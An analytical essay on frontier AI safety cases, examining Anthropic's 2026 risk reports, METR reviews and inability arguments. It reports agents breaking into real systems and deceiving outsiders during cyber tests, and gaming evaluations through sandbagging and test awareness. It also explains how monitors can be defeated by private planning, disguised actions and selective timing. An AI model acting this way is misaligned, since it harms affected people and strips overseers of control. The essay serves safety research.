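In April, Anthropic rated the risk from its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low "but higher than for previous models". It also acknowledged making errors, which it did not think posed significant safety risks for a model of that capability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Anthropic's tolerance for mistakes in its other safeguards thus also depended on the model's inability.

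### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's broader February 2026 risk report also considered whether its models could automate research and development (R&D). Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. One survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in scaffolding or tools. Anthropic concluded that it could not easily, and that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating R&D in any field was therefore very low.

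METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. One difficulty is that the report generalizes from a junior post at Anthropic to every field of research, and some fields may be easier to automate. The sample was also small. Even if all 16 respondents had answered no and had been a random sample of the staff, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. Unanimous respondents could also have been wrong, because they were forecasting what other people could build around the model in three months.

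The survey was less likely than a test of deception to miss an ability because of weak elicitation, since Anthropic's researchers try to get as much useful work out of the model as they can. But research ability is almost entirely a shared skill. A model does the same work whether it speeds up research for a careless developer or a careful one. Once it can do that work, an inability argument can't rely on the model lacking some further skill specific to causing harm.

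The August report, which covered an unreleased system called Model 2, judged research automation by a revised threshold of twice the pace of progress before AI assistance. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. But on a broader capability index it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

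METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Nine months earlier, the company had argued that its models' inability ruled out the risk.

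### Could a model fool the monitors?

METR has also compared companies, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of rogue deployments, in which AI agents run inside a company without its authorisation.

One exercise suggests that the companies were depending on models being unable to plan an attack without writing out their reasoning. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems, playing a misaligned model. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Had the monitors also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

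Unlike a person, who can plan privately, the models do most of their difficult planning in text that a monitor can read. The argument therefore requires that the models be bad at planning without writing the plan down, and that the company read what they write. It can hold even if the models are good at programming or at finding weaknesses in software. The exercise involved one person at one company, so it is rough evidence of how hard the task is. A model might also need much less written planning than a person if it had already learned about such monitors in training.

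### The claim about covert capabilities

The first claim about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The claim covers Mythos 5 and Model 2 as they stood on 15 July. A model could be an excellent programmer and still lack this ability to undermine its own oversight, as long as it could not plan or carry out a harmful act without leaving evidence that Anthropic would notice.

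The supporting evidence comes mostly from evaluations. According to thezvi's summary, the models were bad at reasoning opaquely, keeping relevant matters out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and acting selectively, which means misbehaving only on chosen occasions and makes a pattern harder to find. The summary does not list long-term planning, which was half of the capability claim about Opus 4.6.

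This evidence is circular in the way described earlier, because a model with strong covert capabilities might fail these tests on purpose. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models' covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. thezvi is sceptical of the evidence but thinks the claim is probably true for now, and expects it to become less likely over time.

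Anthropic's training could also weaken the claim. According to thezvi, the report discloses that the company exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure. A model that gets better grades for reasoning that looks good may learn to write acceptable reasoning without thinking any differently. Opaque reasoning would then be an unintended by-product of ordinary training.

### What depends on the claim?

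Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment. It may already know about the problem. If it doesn't, the problem may be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions rare enough for testing to miss. For each kind,

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

The numbered claims cover most of these factors:

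| Kind of misalignment | Chance and expected harm | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It occurs, but the expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely to prevent catastrophic harm (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to occur (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely to prevent it (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Likely to prevent it (Claim 5) |

Two further claims are that Anthropic has considered enough ways for harm to happen (Claim 7) and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low (Claim 8). Claim 1 does not appear in the table because it supports several of the other claims. For example, Anthropic has seen no sign of severe misalignment in its earlier models and takes this as evidence that there was none. That inference works only if the models could not have hidden misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other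 claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

The risk estimate depends heavily on whether a model can hide misalignment, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before testing, that a model is severely misaligned. If it can't hide this, tests would detect it 95% of the time, so a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it can hide it and tests would detect it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8.2%. A misaligned model that can hide is also more likely to get past the safeguards. If it would do so 80% of the time instead of 10%, the chance after a clean result that the model is misaligned and gets past the safeguards is about 6.5% instead of 0.06%.

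Suppose the developer, after all its tests, still sees a 5% chance that the model can hide. The overall risk is then about 0.4%, and 86% of it comes from that 5% chance. A developer can therefore call strong covert capabilities "unlikely" without having shown that the overall risk is very low.

The same ability affects the argument that safeguards would work. For most reversible harms, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many would fall where monitors are watching, and that the company would notice at least one and respond. If the model makes k attempts, monitors cover a fraction m of them, and each covered attempt has a chance d of being noticed, then

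P(at least one noticed) = 1 − (1 − m × d)^k

With 80% coverage, the result depends heavily on how well the model hides:

| Model | Chance of noticing a covered attempt | Attempts | Chance of noticing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor at disguise, acts often | 50% | 10 | 99.4% |
| Good at disguise, acts often | 5% | 10 | 33.5% |
| Poor at disguise, acts once | 50% | 1 | 40% |
| Good at disguise, acts once | 5% | 1 | 4% |

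Disguising actions lowers d, and acting selectively lowers k. A model with both abilities would nearly always escape monitoring that almost always catches a clumsy model. The formula also treats attempts as independent, but if the model finds a place that nobody monitors, all its attempts may go unseen. According to thezvi, the August report discloses a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

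thezvi points out that context-dependent misalignment could appear only when the model is confident that nobody is testing it. Such a model would behave well in every assessment, so calling its misalignment narrow would be little comfort. thezvi also rejects Claim 6, because Anthropic is unlikely to have contained the harm from pervasive misalignment that it had failed to detect.

### From "very low" to "low"

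Anthropic's claims together imply that the risk from misalignment is very low, but the company rated it low rather than very low because its uncertainty had increased. In a later document about Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to recent disclosures about how models behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. So the rating did not change because a test showed that a model had suddenly become good at hiding.

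Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July. Its models had broken into real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment, run by another organisation, gave them internet access. thezvi says that models had such unintended access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic discovered the three break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. Several of the August claims depend on Anthropic noticing a misbehaving model. Here it failed to notice for some time, even though the models were not known to be hiding anything.

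A more serious incident became public on 4 August. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents in a routine cybersecurity test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that an agent built on Mythos 5 took most of these actions and one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple. AISI saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not expected anything so severe. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published its risk report.

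The incident is relevant to an inability argument even though the safety filters were missing, because the argument is supposed to hold without safeguards. It is hard to claim that a model cannot plan or attempt deception over a long task when it has already done so against people who had not agreed to take part. The incident is much weaker evidence about covert capabilities as Anthropic defines them. The people outside the test could see only what the agent sent them, whereas AISI had a record of the agent's actions and was able to reconstruct them. Besides the theory of mind and persuasion needed to deceive an outsider, deceiving an overseer requires hiding the plan from someone who can read the agent's work.

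Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both faults are propensities. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations concern what the models choose to do, so the better results do not restore a claim of inability.

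### Why METR still agreed

METR reviewed the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the catastrophic risk was low, as Anthropic said, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or the alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

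Inability therefore mattered more to METR's conclusion than the order of Anthropic's argument might suggest. Anthropic used inability to support claims about propensity and safeguards, which then supported the rating. Jurkovic and colleagues were less convinced by those claims, so they relied mostly on the limits of the models themselves. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version had made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

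METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its own conclusions. The reviewers could judge whether the report's reasoning was sound, but they did not test the models' covert capabilities themselves.

Assessments based on limited capability need to be renewed often. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Nobody knows whether covert capabilities are improving as quickly, and it would be surprising if they were, given how unevenly deception and detection have developed in games. But a claim that lasted a year at the earlier pace might now last six months, and the models in the August report were already three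 months old when METR's review appeared.

### Abilities conceded and abilities denied

None of the eight claims in the August report says that models are unable to write code, make long plans or persuade people. Anthropic does still rely on some general limits. Part of its case on context-dependent misalignment is that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough. Its specific denials, however, all concern concealment. Each of the abilities it denies is close to something that users want:

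| Ability | Position in August 2026 | Useful work that needs something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing code | Conceded | Software development |
| Carrying out long plans | Largely conceded | Running a project |
| Persuading people | Not denied | Teaching, sales, negotiation |
| Reasoning opaquely | Models do badly | Quick answers without long written reasoning |
| Keeping matters out of written reasoning | Models do badly | Keeping a confidence |
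| Disguising actions | Models do badly | Anticipating what a reviewer will notice |
| Acting selectively | Models do badly | Following instructions that apply only in rare cases |

Developers can no longer argue that their models lack the first three abilities, because they sell those same abilities. The same is becoming true of cybersecurity. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, which means it could not make an inability argument there.

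Opaque reasoning is the most important ability that Anthropic still says its models lack, because METR's exercise suggests that a model needs only modest skill to defeat the monitors once it can plan privately. Developers have a commercial reason to improve this ability, since a model that solves a problem in fewer written steps is faster and cheaper to run. They could keep reasoning in readable text to preserve a safety argument, but they would lose some efficiency, and competitors might not do the same.

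Disguise and selective action overlap less directly with cooperative skills. A good programmer knows what reviewers look for, but a saboteur also has to make a harmful change look innocent and judge when to attempt it. Little ordinary work rewards all of this together, so disguise and timing could lag behind coding and planning. Targeted training could close the gap quickly, though, since the model already has most of the component skills.

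Keeping a secret is harder to separate from ordinary usefulness, as Tang and Khanna found when they tried to remove deception. But a model that keeps a customer's secret can still mention it in reasoning that only the developer reads. The skill specific to harm is keeping the secret from the developer too, and a developer can test for that directly by giving a model something to conceal and checking whether the secret appears in its reasoning.

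## What can a safety case claim once the shared skills are present?

By August 2026 Anthropic had largely stopped claiming that its models could not code and plan, and mainly claimed that they could not conceal what they were doing. Other developers whose models have the shared skills will face the same choice. They can claim that the model lacks a narrower ability, limit the claim to one setting or a few months, argue that the model would not misuse its abilities, or argue that safeguards would stop it. In the longer run they could also favour skills that help more than they harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considered inability arguments appropriate for the models of 2025, but warned that these arguments "may stop applying soon".

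### Denying a smaller ability

A developer can concede that a model has the shared skills but claim that it lacks one skill specific to the harm. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) shows how narrow such a skill can be. In its coercion experiments, testers give one AI agent control over deadlines and the authority to file binding records against another agent or a named person. The tools' descriptions don't suggest using them for threats, so the agent has to notice that it has leverage. The paper calls this execution capability and distinguishes it from acquisition capability, the ability to obtain leverage. A developer could claim that a model is good at using leverage but unable to obtain it. These experiments could not support that claim, because the testers gave the agent its leverage.

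The developer also has to show that the harm requires the missing skill. One way is to run two experiments. Testers first give the model all the other help it needs, let it choose its own approach, and check that it still fails. They then supply the missing skill too, for example by having a human expert do that part, and check that the model succeeds. If the model fails both times, something else is preventing success, and if it succeeds both times, the harm does not require the skill.

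The exercise in which a METR researcher attacked Anthropic's monitors comes fairly close to such a test. The attack worked, but reading the researcher's notes would have exposed it, which suggests that beating monitors like these requires private planning. Google DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires stealth has no comparable support.

A safety case can also concede that a model has a skill but argue that it isn't reliable enough at it. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR put the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes. METR thought an AI agent operating independently on the internet would need high reliability, because it would have to evade police and fraud investigators throughout a complex operation. It also doubted that unreliable agents could speed up AI research tenfold. Checking and correcting AI-written code can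 take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, so a tenfold gain would require agents that work almost without review.

A claim that a model is too unreliable to carry out a harmful plan can quickly stop being true as models improve. If a plan has 20 steps and one failure ends it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the plan 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Customers want the same improvement, so reliability is also something that helpful and harmful work share. The claim is also of little use when an attacker can easily retry.

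### Limiting the claim to a setting

A model may be unable to cause a harm with the access it has, however skilled it is. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, relate this to an operational design domain, the engineering term for the specific conditions in which a system should operate safely. They suggest the term "contextual doubt" for uncertainty about conditions outside the developer's control.

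The overlap weakens a claim about a model's access less than a claim about its skill, because better planning does not by itself give the model new permissions. But a model could use the shared skills to gain more access, for instance by persuading an employee to grant it or by finding a fault in the software that confines the model. The developer therefore has to test whether the model can widen its own access, as well as what it can do with the access it starts with.

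People can also void the claim without changing the model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three sources of such "non-model gains":

- **More computation at run time.** One technique let a small open model, Qwen3-4B, match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini.
- **A better system around the model.** This includes scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Once someone has worked out a good scaffold, others can copy it freely.
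- **Restricted assets.** A government might combine the model with undisclosed software vulnerabilities or classified data that the developer could not use in testing.

They recommend asking what an actor with given resources could get from the model in a given time, because the model's absolute limit is increasingly hard to find. A setting-bound claim should specify the tools, permissions, memory and computing budget it assumes, and should no longer apply if any of them grows beyond what the developer tested. It should also name the model version because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a supplier may update its model without notifying the businesses that build on it.

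### Setting an expiry date

METR used the trend in general capability to decide how long its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would hold. It resampled its test data to estimate many plausible pairs of current time horizon and growth rate for OpenAI's models. It then started the growth 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using a similar model internally before release, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date. This gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it considered too low for catastrophic risk from automated AI research or self-replication. Its conclusion covered the next six months, unless a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power broke the trend.

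A simpler calculation shows how much the date depends on the assumptions. If the horizon doubles every D months and developers have a head start of s months, the time left is

months left = D × log₂(limit / current horizon) − s

With METR's figures for the model and a limit of 20 hours, the results are:

| Current 50% horizon | Doubling time | Head start | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2h 42m (best estimate) | 7 months | None | 20.2 |
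| 2h 42m (best estimate) | 4 months | None | 11.6 |
| 5h 50m (top of the 95% interval) | 7 months | None | 12.4 |
| 5h 50m (top of the 95% interval) | 4 months | None | 7.1 |
| 5h 50m (top of the 95% interval) | 4 months | 2 months | 5.1 |

One test result could thus support a claim for twenty months or for five. Evidence soon favoured the shorter period. METR's forecast covered only OpenAI's models, but Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours, came close to the forecast's worst case two months early. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's older trend implied growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year, while its 2026 update implied a factor of about ten. A developer who had used the older trend to set a one-year margin would have made it about a third as large as needed.

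General capability also predicts a harm-specific skill imperfectly, because the skill may lag behind the trend if nobody trains it or jump ahead if someone does. An expiry date for an inability claim therefore works best alongside a list of events that would end the claim early, such as a new round of training or an unexpected result on a related test.

### Relying on what the model tends to do

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests supporting a trustworthiness argument with "honeypots", realistic scenarios in which a misaligned model would act differently from an aligned one. The shared skills don't contradict such an argument, but they can make its evidence unreliable, because a model with situational awareness may recognise the scenario as a test, and one with theory of mind may work out what the testers hope to see.

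Developers can't protect propensity evidence with fine-tuning, the main remedy for sandbagging. Training a model to behave well in honeypots either changes the tendency they wanted to measure or teaches the model to behave well only in honeypots. They instead need scenarios that the model can't tell from real use, or separate evidence that it can't conceal its intentions. That evidence would have to support another inability claim, about a skill close to those the developers have already conceded the model has.

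Evidence from sources other than the model's behaviour would help a safety case. Google DeepMind suggests examining whether training rewarded harmful goals, or understanding the model's internals well enough to see when it is about to deceive. It calls these methods speculative and says that mathematically proving how a model will behave is feasible only for small networks.

Honeypots can also miss a rare problem even when the model suspects nothing. Suppose a model misbehaves in one situation out of 10,000. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen scenarios would have a 74% chance of finding no misbehaviour, but a million real uses would produce about 100 cases. Scenarios that would tempt a model with almost any harmful goal, such as chances to gain power, should reveal more problems. These scenarios would still miss a model that pursues such a goal only under rare conditions.

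A weak model may appear cooperative in a game only because it is bad at pursuing its own interests, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, and this apparent cooperation could vanish as the model improves. Testers can check by instructing the same model to do the harmful thing. If it succeeds on request but doesn't do it unprompted, its restraint is some evidence of propensity. If it fails on request, its restraint may only reflect a lack of skill.

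### Relying on outside safeguards

A control argument relies on safeguards such as monitoring, access limits, human review and protection for the model's weights. To test the argument, a red team acts as the misaligned model and tries to cause a harmless equivalent of the damage the safeguards are meant to prevent.

The overlap affects this argument too, because the developer still has to claim that the model can't get past the safeguards, and skill with code and an understanding of people can help it do so. This claim is easier to defend than a general inability claim because the developer can strengthen the safeguards as the model improves. The shared skills also improve monitoring, since a model that reads code well is a better reviewer. But a monitor as capable as the model it watches might also be misaligned and collude with it. Google DeepMind suggests using weaker, trusted models as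 monitors, which reduces that risk, but these models are less able to understand the stronger model's work.

Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer who relies on monitoring can't be sure the monitor would detect a completely new kind of attack, and can't estimate the remaining risk without knowing what the attack would do. They suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that the safety case depends less on predicting each attack.

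### Developing skills that help more than they harm

Developers might also reduce the overlap in future models by choosing which skills to improve. *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (Clifton and Martin, 2022) urged the Cooperative AI Foundation to concentrate on skills that reliably improve social welfare, rather than "dangerously dual-use" ones. The foundation adopted the idea of differential progress, which it defines as significant progress on cooperative capabilities relative to progress on those that also serve deception, manipulation or disempowering others.

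Dafoe and colleagues had already suggested some candidates, including cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoffs. Cheap talk is a candidate because listeners can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit them. But they have to notice when a channel is harming them, and the people whom chatbots persuaded of false conspiracy theories did not reliably notice. Other candidates are trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) repeats these examples as ways to favour honest communication when theory of mind could serve either honesty or deception.

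Reputation can support coercion as well as cooperation, but a coercive reputation may be harder to sustain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that an agent building a reputation for carrying out threats would have to absorb the losses from doing so and escape punishment afterwards.

The more convincing candidates are mostly features of an agent's surroundings. For example, hardware that verifies an agent's observations helps an honest agent prove what it saw without making a dishonest agent a better liar. This hardware avoids the overlap because it is not a skill of the model, so in a safety case it would support a setting-bound claim or a control argument. Model skills with the same advantage are much harder to name.

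To measure whether a skill helps cooperation more than coercion, researchers could train two copies of a model that differ only in that skill, then compare them in many environments. They would record how much the skill improves outcomes for everyone and how much it improves the model's own results when the model threatens or deceives. Suppose one skill raises the cooperative score by 20 points and the coercive score by 5, while another raises them by 30 and 25. The first skill has the better ratio, 4 to 1 instead of 1.2 to 1, although it adds less cooperation. Which skill looks safer could depend on which environments researchers choose and how much weight they give to harm. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* observes that some properties appear only when agents interact, so testing one agent alone can't measure them.

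No established measure of this kind exists yet. The Cooperative AI Foundation has invited research on how far differential development is possible. It has also funded a project by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to measure coercive capabilities and the risks they pose at different levels.

Even a good ratio would not establish inability. If a model were 3 points below the developer's limit on coercion, the skill that adds 5 points would put it over the limit, even though that skill helps four times as much as it harms. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies the idea to policy. It proposes restricting AI that can automate AI research and supporting AI that helps with forecasting or negotiating agreements. It acknowledges that outsiders might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one, which is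 more likely if the two need similar skills.

### How much confidence can the arguments add?

Each of these claims is weaker than a plain inability claim, so developers will probably need to combine them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives one reason to combine even inability claims with each other. Models are likely to pass tests of general skills, such as situational awareness or stealth, before they pass tests of a particular harm. Claims that a model lacks those general skills therefore tend to fail first, and by then the developer needs separate tests for each serious harm.

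Combining claims helps only if each one is enough by itself to rule out the harm. When all parts of an argument must be true, each added part lowers confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues studied a small part of the cyberattack template, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim has seven components. If they are independent and each has probability p, confidence in the claim is p⁷, so 95% confidence requires about 99.3% for each component. With illustrative component probabilities between 60% and 90%, confidence in the claim was only 17%.

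If a developer has two independent arguments of seven components each, and either would be enough, then 95% confidence that at least one holds requires only 77.6% confidence in each argument, or about 96.4% in each component. That is still demanding, but it allows about five times as much doubt about each component as a single seven-component argument would.

The benefit shrinks if the arguments can fail for the same reason. Barrett and colleagues note that claims may be correlated because the same team, budget or research supports them, and that two arguments add the most confidence when they rely on different mechanisms. The probabilities are also uncertain. To make such estimates reproducible, they asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini to act as a panel of experts. The panel put the chance that a model would scheme its way past fine-tuning at 19%, and its answers varied little when the exercise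 was repeated. Agreement among copies of one model shows that the method is consistent, but it is weak evidence that the 19% is right.

### An internal coding assistant

Suppose an AI company uses an assistant that writes and tests code, runs projects lasting many hours, and anticipates reviewers' objections. The harm in question is that it sabotages the company's safety software. The company could consider five claims:

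| Claim | Does it remain? | Main evidence | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant lacks the coding and planning skills for sabotage | No | It uses those skills every day | Already false |
| It can't plan the sabotage without writing the plan down | For now | Tests of unwritten reasoning, and its written reasoning at work | A new model, or training that changes how it reasons |
| It can't release code without approval | Yes, in this setting | Permission records and testers' attempts to get around them | New tools or permissions |
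| It has no tendency to sabotage | Yes, but weakly | Realistic test scenarios and its written reasoning | Signs that it recognises the tests |
| Reviewers and monitors would catch an attempt | Yes, within limits | Exercises in which testers play the assistant | More code than reviewers can check properly |

The claims about unwritten planning and about tendency both use the assistant's written reasoning as evidence. Reasoning that shows no plan and no wish to cause harm appears to support both claims, but it supports neither if the assistant can think one thing and write another. METR relied on similar evidence when it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was unlikely to have "the capability or inclination" to mislead METR significantly without leaving traces. METR called its evidence weak. It had read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI had assured it that training had put no direct pressure on the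 model to hide misaligned reasoning, but METR did not verify this assurance.

Two claims are more likely to be false together if both depend on the same written reasoning, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being false, and either would prevent the sabotage if true. If the claims were independent, both would be false 1% of the time. If there is a 5% chance that the written reasoning is misleading and makes both false, and each claim's overall chance of being false is still 10%, both would be false about 5.3% of the time. Running more test scenarios until the claim about tendency has only a 6% chance of being false would lower this only to about 5.1%. Adding an independent safeguard that fails 10% of the time would lower the chance that both claims are false and the safeguard fails to about 0.5%.

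The safeguard is independent of the two claims only if it uses different evidence. METR's exercise suggests that monitors work much better when they read the model's reasoning, but if that reasoning were misleading, the monitor would fail along with the two claims. The company could run this monitor and also have people check the finished code without seeing the assistant's explanation. When a new model replaces the assistant, the permission records will still apply, but testers will have to find out whether the new model can get around them. They will also have to repeat the tests of unwritten planning and tendency from the beginning.
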